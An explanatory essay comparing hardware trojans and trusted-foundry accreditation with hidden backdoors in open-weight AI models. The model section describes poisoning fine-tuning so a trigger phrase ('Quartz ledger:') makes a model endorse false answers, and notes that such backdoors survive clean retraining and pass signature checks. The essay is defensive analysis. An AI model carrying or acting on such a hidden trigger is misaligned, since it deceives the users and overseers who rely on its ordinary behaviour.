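# Hardware Trojans and Trusted Foundries as Precedents for Untrusted AI Models

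## How chips and AI models are made, and where a maker could hide something

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a computer chip that makes it misbehave, usually only under a condition the attacker chose. Concern about trojans grew as the chip industry split into companies that design chips but own no factories, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, and foundries that manufacture those designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan. Armed forces also depend on outside foundries because they buy too few chips to keep a modern factory busy. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the problem in a 2005 report. Over the next two decades, chip buyers tried accrediting makers, auditing their production records, testing and imaging finished chips, and dividing the work so that they did not have to trust any one maker.

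AI models now raise a similar problem. A company could train hidden behaviour into a model and then publish the model as a file of numbers that anyone may download and run. How much of the experience with chips applies to AI models depends on what each maker controls and what the buyer can see.

### From specification to finished chip

The customer or the design company first writes a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, at what size and on how much power. Engineers at the design company then describe the logic in a language similar to a programming language, and software translates the description into a network of logic gates, tiny circuits that each compute one elementary function. The design company already depends on outsiders at this stage, because its designers pick ready-made gates and similar blocks, called standard cells, from a library that the foundry typically supplies,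 and they often license larger blocks from other firms.

In the next step, layout, software places each cell on the silicon and routes the wires between the cells. The result is a file of geometric shapes, usually in the GDSII format, that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. This file is the last thing the design company makes itself. The foundry, or a specialist firm, turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. The foundry then builds the transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A packaging firm cuts the wafer into single chips and mounts each one in a case with electrical contacts. A machine then tests the chip by feeding it input patterns and comparing the outputs with the correct ones.

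As manufacturing costs rose, design companies handed fabrication, packaging and testing to third parties, which *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) treats as normal. The factory test is designed to catch manufacturing defects such as broken wires, so a chip can pass it while containing an extra circuit that no test pattern activates. Whatever is built into the silicon usually stays there, because nobody can patch a gate as they would a program.

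### Trojan, trigger and payload

Engineers divide a hardware trojan into two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is the harmful action that follows.

A payload can be as simple as a change to a processor's privilege check, the small circuit that determines whether a program may access protected memory or settings. The operating system runs with full privileges and ordinary applications with fewer. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered this circuit in the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. They replaced three cells with cells of the opposite function in one version, and two in another. The swaps were between inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and buffers, which pass their input on unchanged. The wiring did not have to change because the swapped cells connect at the same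 points. The altered circuit allowed every request, so any application could read the cryptographic keys in protected memory. Dorschel and colleagues did not have the altered chip manufactured.

Their trojan has no trigger. It is always on, and they concede that it would come to light as soon as an ordinary application tried something forbidden and succeeded. A trigger removes that weakness. In a textbook case that *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) reproduces, the trojan inverts a value P whenever two internal signals, T1 and T2, are both 1:

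P′ = P XOR (T1 AND T2)

Let P be the result of the privilege check, where 1 means "allowed", and let P′ be the altered result. P′ almost always equals P, but when T1 and T2 are both 1, a refusal becomes a permission.

The attacker wants signals that are almost never 1 by accident. Suppose there are two, and each is 1 in one clock cycle out of ten thousand, independently of the other. Both are then 1 in one cycle out of a hundred million. At 50 million cycles a second, the speed for which Dorschel and colleagues laid out their processor, that happens every two seconds on average. With four such signals, the average wait is about six years, but an attacker who knows which instructions set all four can still activate the payload at will. This is why a stealthy trigger needs extra gates, and why Dorschel and colleagues expect that a triggered version of their trojan would need many more exchanged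 cells.

Some triggers need no contact with the attacker. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, describes a time bomb whose payload takes effect when a counter reaches 2^k − 1. If the counter advances once per cycle at the same 50 million cycles a second, k = 50 gives a delay of about 260 days, much longer than any factory test.

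The opportunity to insert a trojan varies widely between production steps. Somebody who can edit the logic description may need only a few lines of code, and a firm that plants a trojan in a licensed block reaches every chip that contains the block. The same survey concludes that earlier insertion generally takes the attacker less effort and has wider effects. A foundry is more constrained. Its staff have only the shapes in the layout, as *T-TER* (2019) points out, not the readable description those shapes came from. To add a circuit, they must find empty space on the silicon for the extra cells and wire them to a signal worth corrupting. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) rates those two tasks as the hardest part of the attack.

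Exchanging cells avoids both tasks. Dorschel and colleagues argue that a single foundry employee with access to the files could do it, and so could an outsider who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry. The other foundry staff would then manufacture the altered design without knowing it had been changed. If the whole foundry were malicious, it could also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors while leaving their shapes alone. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against an unrestricted attacker, so they limit their study to exchanged cells. A success rate for a chip defence therefore applies only to the kind of attacker the researchers assumed.

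### From training data to published weights

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet, and runs a training program over it. For each passage, the program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. The developer then fine-tunes the model in a second, much shorter round of training on chosen examples of good behaviour, often guided by human ratings of its answers as well. Finally, the developer may publish the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models. Anyone can then download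 the weights, which makes it an open-weight model, but the training data and the full record of the training usually stay with the publisher.

In chip production, the design company hands its design over to a foundry. Model production often has no such hand-over, because one organisation can choose the data, write the training code, run it and upload the result. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists what an attacker might control during training: part of the data, the labels (the correct answers for the examples), the model's parameters, or the code. A malicious publisher controls all four, and even an honest one may pass on somebody else's sabotage, since developers build on public datasets and other people's models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, Reese,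 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of those datasets and models.

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only on a chosen input or condition. Reese and colleagues use the term AI trojans, and the terms trigger and payload carry over from chips unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. With the phrase in front, the finished model answers Quito. The phrase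 is the trigger, and agreement with the false suggestion is the payload.

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on prompts without the trigger. In Khilar's models it stayed at about 88%, the same as it would have been without the backdoor, so ordinary use gives the owner no hint. Guessing the exact trigger is hopeless because it is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 sequences of that length. Khilar thinks it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work, which would make the search somewhat easier. The models were small and the task artificial, but attackers also have other methods. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey,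 reports backdoors inserted during fine-tuning that succeed more than 90% of the time with very little injected text, and others introduced through the human ratings used in training.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests what happens when a developer downloads a compromised model and fine-tunes it only on clean data. The model at first got better at its task, and the backdoor survived. In these experiments, a quarter to a half of the original training examples were poisoned. That is a large share for an outsider to slip in, but a publisher who wants a backdoor can choose any share.

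Models also differ from chips in that no design specifies their weights in advance, which will matter for every method of inspection. A chip's layout specifies where each transistor goes, and the foundry's job is to copy it. A model's developer chooses the data and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, so even an honest developer cannot say what any one weight should be. Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up trigger-like weaknesses with no attacker involved, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. A strange reaction in a model may therefore be just an accident of training, whereas an extra gate that appears nowhere in a chip's layout is strong evidence that something went wrong at the factory.

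### The clean reference and the three buyers

A clean reference is a design, chip or model that the buyer knows is unaltered and can compare with a suspect one. Chip researchers call this a "golden" reference. Whether a buyer has one depends mostly on what the buyer made.

A defence contractor that designs its own chip and sends the layout to a foundry knows what it should get back. The finished chip is, in the words of *T-TER*, "a literal black box", but the contractor can compare it with the layout or with sample chips that it has examined thoroughly. *HOACS* (Hossain, Showers and colleagues, 2024) describes such a buyer as trusting the design stage and distrusting the stages after it. If the buyer also has access to a trusted foundry, it can trust fabrication too.

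A contractor that buys a finished processor from a catalogue is much worse off, because it never had the design. The company that sells the chip decided what went into it, and the buyer doesn't know anyone involved, from the designers to the testing firm. Hossain and colleagues add that the designer of an off-the-shelf chip can fit in a larger and more complex trojan than a foundry can. A foundry that tampers with someone else's design has to keep the chip's size, power use and timing close to what the customer expects, while the designer of an off-the-shelf chip sets those figures itself and can allow for the trojan.

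Armed forces also mostly buy finished chips. Hossain and colleagues put the share at 72% of the US Defense Department's chips, citing data the department published in 2014. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) put it at about 98% of the components in defence applications, citing a 2022 think-tank article. Both figures are second-hand and may not count the same things, so they do not establish a trend, but by either figure off-the-shelf chips are the norm.

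Hasan and colleagues observe that most work on hardware trojans assumes the threat comes from the foundry or from the vendor of a licensed block, and that most countermeasures need a clean chip, a view of the design, or the freedom to change the design before fabrication. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip has none of these.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as someone who buys an off-the-shelf chip. One party controlled both design and manufacture, and the user receives only the finished product. Reese and colleagues observe that many organisations now get models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of the training data and process. For that reason, their programme concentrated on inspecting finished models. When a chip defence has a good record, it therefore matters which kind of buyer it protected. Model users have no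 equivalent of a chip's layout, so they can't use a defence that depends on one.

The likeness is not complete, and part of the difference favours the model user. The file contains every weight exactly. The user can copy it and run it as often as the budget allows, whereas a detailed look at the inside of a chip typically destroys the sample. Some model users even have a clean reference of a sort. Suppose a supplier has fine-tuned a well-known base model that the user already trusts. The user can then subtract, as Khilar does:

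ΔW = W − W_ref

Here W is the suspect model's weights, W_ref is the trusted model's weights, and ΔW is everything the supplier's fine-tuning changed. With W_ref to compare against, this user is closer to the contractor that has its own layout. But the subtraction can't show whether the base model itself hides something, and if the supplier trained the model from scratch, there is no W_ref to subtract.

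### What a signature proves

Software publishers have long used hashes and digital signatures to protect their files, and both work for model weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the publisher processes its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the user knows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

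This stops some attacks. If a criminal breaks into a download site and replaces the weights with altered ones, the check will fail. A signature on a chip layout would likewise reveal that an outsider had tampered with the file on its way to the foundry, but it gives no protection once the foundry has opened the file.

The signature check shows who released the file and that it is intact. It doesn't show that the model is trustworthy, because the signature covers whatever the file contained when it was signed. If Khilar had signed the "Quartz ledger:" model, the signature would be valid and the model would still output Quito. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that a checksum, a simple use of hashes, is no evidence of harmless behaviour when it arrives with a malicious model. An honest publisher with poisoned training data would sign the backdoored weights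 without knowing about the backdoor. Safe file formats have a similar limit. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the SafeTensors format prevents attacks in which opening a model file runs malicious code on the user's computer, but it does nothing about how the model behaves.

A signature helps against a dishonest publisher only by making the release hard to disown if a backdoor is found later. Signing is far from routine for open-weight models. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes its adoption as limited and finds no standard integrity check that works across platforms.

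## Trusting the maker: the US Trusted Foundry program

A signature cannot show whether a maker is honest, so the US Defense Department tried to establish this directly for chip makers. Its Trusted Foundry program, later renamed the trusted supplier program, accredits companies that design and manufacture custom chips for military use. It also pays for guaranteed access to some of their production lines. The reasoning is that if nobody can fully check a finished chip, the buyer has to control the people and places that make it.

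### The argument of 2005

The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) states that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to reconstruct its circuit) could reliably reveal an unwanted change.

For that claim the task force relied on a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip manufacturers. Goodall thought that finding every hidden behaviour by feeding in test signals would probably involve too many cases for any computer to try. He thought shortcuts probably existed, but asked how good they would have to be for modern warfare. Imaging would have to resolve single transistors, which the packaging and upper wiring layers would obscure, and removing the packaging would help only a little. He also asked how the cost of checking would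 compare with the cost of building a small factory. His doubts were reasonable when he gave the briefing in 2004, but they were one expert's judgement, not an experimental result.

The board had firmer evidence that chip manufacturing was leaving the United States. It expected 59 factories worldwide to be processing 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, by the end of 2005. Only 16 of them would be in the United States, and most of those made a single kind of product, such as memory. One of the 16, or at most three, could make trusted chips for the Defense Department. Taiwan had about two thirds of the world's foundry capacity.

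The board worried about more than Trojans. A foreign foundry could read classified information in the layouts it received, or shorten a chip's life by slightly changing the manufacturing process. A foreign government could refuse to supply the United States. Natural disasters could also interrupt supply. An earthquake in September 1999 had closed every factory in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, and the plants took weeks to restart.

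The board therefore wanted both "trusted" chips and an "assured" supply of them. A chip is trusted if the user can rely on it to work as expected and to be free of compromise. Its supply is assured if somebody will be able to manufacture it for as long as the weapon is in service. A program can do well on one and badly on the other, and the Trusted Foundry program has a much clearer record on supply than on trojans.

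### From a contract to an accreditation scheme

Sources disagree about whether the program started in 2003 or 2004. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, begins its account with an October 2003 memo in which Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a trusted chip strategy. In January 2004 the department set up a pilot with the National Security Agency (NSA), which led to a contract with IBM and the creation of the Trusted Access Program Office to arrange the government's access to chip makers. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from Congress's audit office, gives 2004. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a workshop, gives both years for the program, and dates the access office to 2004 in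 one chapter and 2006 in another.

The general approach goes back at least to the 1990s. According to the Defense Science Board, in the ten years before 2005 the government got its classified chips mainly from dedicated plants, such as one at the NSA and another at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. Chip technology then advanced so fast that the NSA's plant became obsolete. Officials thought it would cost too much to keep up to date, so the government rented space in a commercial factory instead.

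The IBM contract was "take or pay". Each year the government paid a fixed sum in advance for a set amount of prototyping, production and licensed design blocks. It could exchange one kind of service for another, but it lost whatever it didn't use by the end of the year. The government decided each year whether to continue the contract, which could run for up to ten years. IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that weapons programs could place a last order. The staff needed to protect the product could hold security clearances up to Secret, the middle of the three main US levels, and a highly automated plant needed fewer such staff.

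In 2005 the program was meant to cover only the foundry's own steps, although the board rated design and mask-making as very high risk because people at those stages work directly with the design files. The Defense Department extended the program over the following years. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) began to accredit companies for design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing, and for brokering between customers and factories.

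DMEA's web page *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. An accredited supplier commits to preventing tampering and protecting the chips from reverse engineering. It must also keep an assured chain of custody (a record of who held the parts at each stage) and give no reasonable cause to fear that supply will be interrupted. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a slide presentation from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), argues the accredited companies' case and gives the criteria for accreditation. These include security-cleared premises and staff, internal and external audits, and controls on quality, the manufacturing process and changes to it.

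A personnel clearance follows a government investigation into a person's background. A facility clearance is a decision that a company may handle classified work at a given site, and it takes account of who owns the company. Accreditation is limited to particular services at a particular site. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists the GlobalFoundries plant in Essex Junction, Vermont, as a foundry, mask maker, broker and provider of post-processing, but lists a General Dynamics office in Minnesota only for design and brokerage. A chip is therefore covered from end to end only if every company that handles it is accredited for the work it does.

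DMEA also sorts suppliers into categories, and Category 1A has the most stringent protection measures. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate issued to BAE Systems, links Category 1A to the department's Mission Assurance Category 1, the class for systems vital to military forces. The certificate took effect in January 2018 and was due for renewal two years later.

Since 2012 a Defense Department instruction has required critical military systems to use accredited suppliers for any chip designed, manufactured or adapted specifically for military use. A participant in the National Academies workshop pointed out that the rule does not cover off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of what the armed forces buy. The Defense Science Board hoped that anonymity would give those chips some protection, because a factory that does not know which of its chips will end up in a missile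 will find it harder to target the missile. The board conceded that this protection might not be complete. An attacker willing to alter every chip of a given model would not need to know where each one went.

### The plants change owners

By August 2014 the program had 64 accredited suppliers, but GAO found that IBM was the only one with leading-edge technology that met the department's needs. Two months later IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. The companies completed the transfer in July 2015.

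Air Force official David Walker said at the National Academies workshop that the sale broke the trusted supply chain by voiding the facility clearances at both plants that the contract used, in Burlington, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York. During the US government's review of the foreign takeover, GlobalFoundries promised to continue the trusted services without interruption until at least 2018. By March 2016, its former IBM operation was again an accredited foundry, one of 22 full-service foundries among 72 suppliers.

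The department kept getting its chips, but it was lucky that the buyer was willing to cooperate. GAO blamed the department for depending on a single source and for failing to look for alternatives when the Defense Science Board first raised the issue. Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said at the 2016 workshop that "the trusted foundry era is over" for advanced manufacturing processes.

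Later events mostly proved him right. The industry names each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm), which once described the smallest features on the chip and is now mostly a label. Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. In 2005 the most advanced process was 90 nm. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process and stayed with 12 nm and older ones, so the department's main trusted foundry was no longer competing to make the most advanced chips.

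GlobalFoundries did come to offer more advanced trusted manufacturing. Its plant in Malta, New York, which runs the 12 nm process, received Category 1A accreditation, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. But 12 nm was still behind the leading edge. A chart in the 2024 NDIA presentation classes everything from 3,000 nm down to 12 nm as mature or "state-of-the-practice", and reserves "state-of-the-art" for 10, 7 and 5 nm. The Defense Science Board had used "tier 2" for foundries two to four generations behind the leading edge, and by that measure 12 nm was already tier 2 when the chart appeared.

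In September 2023 the department signed a ten-year, $3.1 billion contract with GlobalFoundries. Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, puts the initial payment at $17.3 million. The contract covers manufacturing and gives the department and its contractors access to the company's design libraries and early access to technologies still in development. Munoz calls it the third ten-year agreement between the two, but GlobalFoundries had owned the former IBM plants for only eight years, so the count presumably includes the contracts that IBM signed.

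The East Fishkill plant has changed hands again and now belongs to onsemi, which makes power chips there, and DMEA accredited it in Category 1A in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). One of the two sites that once supplied the department's most advanced chips is still trusted, but for a different kind of product.

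SkyWater, another accredited foundry, shows how closely accreditation is tied to the factory. Defense and Munitions dates the first accreditation of its Minnesota factory to 2010, before the company existed. When the factory became SkyWater in 2017, DMEA accredited it again, less than two weeks after the company was formed, according to SkyWater (2017). DMEA presumably relied on what it already knew about the site to decide so quickly.

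IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers, completed its purchase of SkyWater on July 31, 2026, in a deal that Verdict values at about $1.8 billion. SkyWater continues as a subsidiary under its own name, still describes itself as a Category 1A foundry and says it remains committed to its other customers. Its chief executive promised when the deal was announced in January that protections for customers' designs would not change, Manufacturing Dive reported. Because IonQ is American, the sale did not raise the problem of foreign ownership that had led the IBM plants to lose their clearances.

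The deal raised a different concern, because several of IonQ's rivals have their chips made at SkyWater. The Federal Trade Commission looked into whether IonQ might restrict their access to the factory or see their confidential information, and ended the waiting period early, on July 28. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2026) explained that SkyWater's rivals gave quantum companies enough alternatives and that there was insufficient evidence of harm to competition. That judgement was about competition in quantum computing. A defence contractor with layouts on SkyWater's computers has its own reasons to care who can read them, and it has far fewer foundries to choose from because they must also be accredited.

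### Small orders, expensive factories

Critics of the program usually start with money. The Defense Science Board estimated that military demand had fallen from 7% of the chip market in the 1970s to between 1% and 2% in 2004, or roughly $3.6 billion out of $214 billion. Custom chips, the only kind the program covers, accounted for perhaps $300 million to $400 million of that, and the board suspected that this estimate was too high. A leading-edge factory cost about $3 billion, so a year of the department's custom orders came to little more than a tenth of that, spread over at least 50 to 60 new critical designs.

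Each new design also needs its own set of masks, which at 90 nm cost more than $1 million. That adds ten cents to each phone chip in a production run of ten million, but a thousand dollars to each chip for a radar that needs only a thousand. Foundries help customers with prototypes in the hope of large orders later, and the board saw little reason for them to help a customer whose lifetime needs might fill only a few wafers.

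The department could therefore rent capacity on a line that commercial customers kept busy, but it could not stop a company from leaving the business. The board recognized this a decade before IBM left, when it called the foundry contracts "only a temporary measure" and judged that they were not a realistic long-term way to supply either the department or industry. It wanted the government to counter the subsidies that drew factories abroad and to help develop equipment that could make small batches of custom chips at a reasonable cost. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented in part. He supported the trusted foundry but did not think it was the department's job to rebuild a healthy and very profitable industry.

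The obvious way out is to stop ordering custom chips. Engineers can often use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) instead, a standard chip whose logic the buyer configures after purchase. The board reprinted a comparison by Lockheed Martin for one space system:

| | Custom chips | FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| One-off development cost | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Development time | 27 months | 5 months |
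| Weight | 260 pounds | 412 pounds |
| Power | 2,600 watts | 4,200 watts |

The FPGA version is much cheaper and quicker to develop, but its weight and power consumption are about 60% higher, which is a serious drawback in orbit. It still requires trust, since an FPGA is an off-the-shelf chip, and the board warned that such intricate parts are harder to validate.

Supporters answer that the program was never meant only to supply cheap, modern chips. DMEA describes guaranteed access for small orders as a key part of the program, and one that no other source provides. According to slides NDIA showed in 2022, trusted suppliers also keep parts available well after commercial manufacturers would have dropped them. Weapons manufacturers need this because, as the Defense Science Board had found, the chips in a complex weapon's design are often close to the end of their commercial life by the time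 the weapon goes into production. From then on, the manufacturer needs a supplier that keeps the old fabrication process running.

Some designs would perform worse on a newer manufacturing process. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation* describes a Category 1A line with features of 0.35 micrometres (350 nm), which was already several generations old in 2005. Sandia chose that size because larger devices suit analog circuits and are more likely to survive radiation, shock and swings in temperature. The complaint that trusted chips are generations behind therefore matters little for a nuclear weapon's electronics. It matters much more for signal processing and research into new systems, where the board thought the military needed the fastest chips available. The economic objection is strongest for those uses, and the program's record since 2014 supports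 it well.

Secrecy is a better argument for accreditation. A customer with a classified design has to send the layout to somebody, and no examination of the finished chip can show whether the foundry kept a copy. Cleared staff and premises address that risk directly, and they would still be useful if Goodall had been wrong about testing and every trojan were easy to find. (The argument has little bearing on accrediting AI developers, since somebody who downloads an open-weight model does not have to send the publisher any secrets.)

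The evidence that accreditation prevents trojans is weaker. The number of suppliers and the size of the contracts show how much accredited capacity the department could use, but not how often somebody tried to sabotage an accredited line or how often the controls would have stopped it. Accreditation should make such sabotage less likely, because the attack that Dorschel and colleagues describe needs only one foundry employee with access to the layout, and clearances and access controls reduce the number of people who have it. But investigators check an employee's past, not the chips the employee will handle later, so if they are wrong about one person, somebody still has to notice a handful of exchanged cells.

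The Defense Science Board called for managing risk, because avoiding it altogether would cost too much even if it were possible. At the National Academies' 2016 workshop, the senior defence official Kristen Baldwin said the Department of Defense had to find a way to get both trust and access from the commercial market. The department has since moved some way towards "zero trust", in which evidence about the chip counts for more than its maker's status, but it has not dropped accreditation. Under a department instruction, the acquisition office must provide access to accredited suppliers "where appropriate", and other officials must develop "evidence-based assurance".

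## Trusting production records: zero trust and quantifiable assurance

The idea of "zero trust" came from computer security. For years, organisations had defended the perimeter of their networks and left everything inside exposed to anyone who got through. Under zero trust, they design their defences on the assumption that intruders are already inside and that honest staff will make mistakes. In 2019 Lisa Porter, then deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argued in *The U.S. Defense Department’s New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* for treating chips the same way.

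Porter objected to relying on guarded factories because perimeters fail, as they had in computer networks, and because such factories tie the armed forces to old technology while commercial foundries move ahead. She said that moving from a 130 nm process to a 10 nm one improved performance five- to tenfold, which matters a great deal in a weapon with tight limits on size, weight and power. She accepted that trusted foundries still met a need for older chips, but she wanted the department to use data to decide how far to trust a chip, whichever foundry had made it. The performance gain is a good reason to buy from commercial foundries, but it doesn't show whether their data would expose a trojan.

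In May 2020 Mark Lewis, the department's director of research and engineering for modernization, told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. He cited the risk from insiders, according to ExecutiveGov's *Mark Lewis on Pentagon’s Zero Trust Approach to Microelectronics Procurement*. The department would now assume that nothing it bought was safe and validate everything before use. IBM's exit had already shown the danger of relying on only one or two trusted sources. At an event the following month, which MeriTalk covered, Lewis said that a buyer in that position is in trouble if those suppliers stop manufacturing.

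Taken literally, "validate everything" requires reliable checks of finished chips, which the Defense Science Board considered impossible in 2005. The Department of Defense's answer was to check how chips were designed and made as well, a method it called quantifiable assurance.

### From a list of threats to an accepted risk

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) sets out the steps. The team that needs the chip lists the ways an adversary could attack it and how serious each would be. It then matches the attacks with countermeasures and works out what risk remains, a procedure called attack-countermeasure analysis. Next, the team writes a plan for carrying out the countermeasures and justifies the remaining risk. Finally, outside reviewers check that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.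 The department first gave that job to the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of military laboratories, and later agreed that a military service could choose other experts.

Dorschel and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody swaps a few cells in the layout. The team would add this attack to the list and rate the damage. As countermeasures, it could compare the file that the mask-maker used with the layout that the designer released, and log everyone who opened the file. The plan would name the person who makes the comparison and the date. An insider might still change the shapes after the comparison or falsify its result, and the team would have to explain why it could accept that remaining risk.

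Some countermeasures withhold information from the foundry. Designers can leave secret functions out of the silicon and program them in after manufacture. The State Department made this easier in August 2019, when it clarified that the US Munitions List does not restrict chips whose defence-specific parts have not yet been programmed. A program for new military GPS receivers took this route because no accredited foundry then offered the technology it needed, and getting permission took more than two years. The approach protects secrets well, but a foundry can still add a trojan without knowing the chip's purpose.

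The most distinctive part of the method is its use of production data. A foundry processes wafers in batches called lots and measures them constantly, because small deviations ruin chips. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, gives examples of what a buyer might look for in those measurements:

- An unexpected delay of a lot may mean that somebody had time to tamper with it.
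- A lot that the foundry processed differently from the others needs an explanation.
- A count of chips higher than the order suggests that the foundry is making extra copies of the design.

None of these proves tampering, since machines also break down and delay lots for innocent reasons. Assuming that a chip is clean because its records look normal is a more dangerous mistake. If somebody alters the layout before the foundry makes the masks, every wafer carries the same trojan and no lot looks unusual. Only a comparison with the released layout would catch the change.

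The records also come from the foundry. Coleman concedes that the method depends on foundries being willing to share their data, but a willing foundry could still share false data. Independent reviewers may notice contradictions between thousands of measurements, and one dishonest employee would struggle to falsify them all. Dishonest managers could do so more easily, as could an AI developer that wrote its own training logs. "Zero trust" is therefore a misleading name for this part of the method, because a buyer who no longer trusts the foundry's staff still trusts its record-keeping.

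### A missed deadline and an impossible test

A December 2019 law required the Defense Department to set security standards for the chips it buys by January 1, 2021. Purchases from January 2023 onward had to meet them. The department chose quantifiable assurance to comply for advanced custom chips, but missed the 2021 deadline. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that work had only started in earnest in July 2020, and also blamed the pandemic and the departure of key people. The president's budget for fiscal 2022 requested $243.2 million for secure design and development of the method, but Coleman still found its development under-resourced in 2023.

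The department had wanted the Navy's laboratory at Crane, Indiana, and the NSA to lead the work, with Crane running the prototype projects and the NSA analysing the threats. In April 2021 the NSA declined because it could not expand its capacity as fast as the department required, though it later offered to help in a supporting role. Its refusal left a serious gap, since every later step of the method builds on the list of threats.

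Officials also disagreed about whether the method should replace accreditation. Internal documents from 2020 described accreditation as outdated and on its way out. But in its comments on a draft of the inspector general's report, the research and engineering office said the new method was "not intended to replace" accreditation and that a program could count an accredited supplier as one of its countermeasures. In April 2022 the deputy under secretary wrote that nobody could plan a transition until the method had been shown to work.

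That July, in a passage Coleman reprints, a congressional committee objected that the department wanted proof of protection at least equal to that of the trusted foundry model. The committee feared that this was "an insurmountable hurdle." Its concern was reasonable, since nobody had measured how much protection accreditation gives against trojans and the new method therefore had no level to match.

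The committee was too confident, though. It reasoned that chip companies already use such data for quality control on millions of chips a day. But quality control is designed to catch accidental defects, and a saboteur may know which measurements the factory takes and choose a change that affects none of them.

### The Air Force panel of 2023

The committee ordered an independent review by the chief scientist of the Air Force, Victoria Coleman. She assembled 27 experts from government, universities, defence contractors and the chip industry. One of them, Kerry Bernstein, had declared the trusted foundry era over in 2016. Coleman presented their consensus in August 2023.

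The panel described the Trusted Foundry program, then two decades old, as "based on trusting humans" and quantifiable assurance as based on trusting data. It concluded that the program mainly protects secrets, by using cleared staff to keep classified designs from unauthorized people. The program relies on the foundry's ordinary commercial practice to keep the chips unaltered, without checking that it does. The panel thought it reasonable to believe that cleared staff had not sabotaged a production line, but said that no one could prove it.

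The panel criticized the alternative, "quantifiable assurance," nearly as strongly. It called the term a misnomer because nobody can measure assurance. Calculating the probability that a chip is clean requires knowing how often adversaries attempt sabotage and how often the checks catch it, and Coleman reports neither figure. In the department's pilot project, the analysts treated all threats as equally risky because they had no estimates of likelihood or impact. The panel instead recommended "assurance cases," which state a claim about the chip, the argument for it, the evidence and every assumption, so that a critic can see which part is weak.

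The pilot was part of Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a program run by Microsoft. The defence contractors BAE and Raytheon designed three chips. Intel made two of them on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on a 12 nm process. Design began in November 2021, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023. Encouragingly, the companies already collected nearly all the data the department wanted. The reviewers also found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

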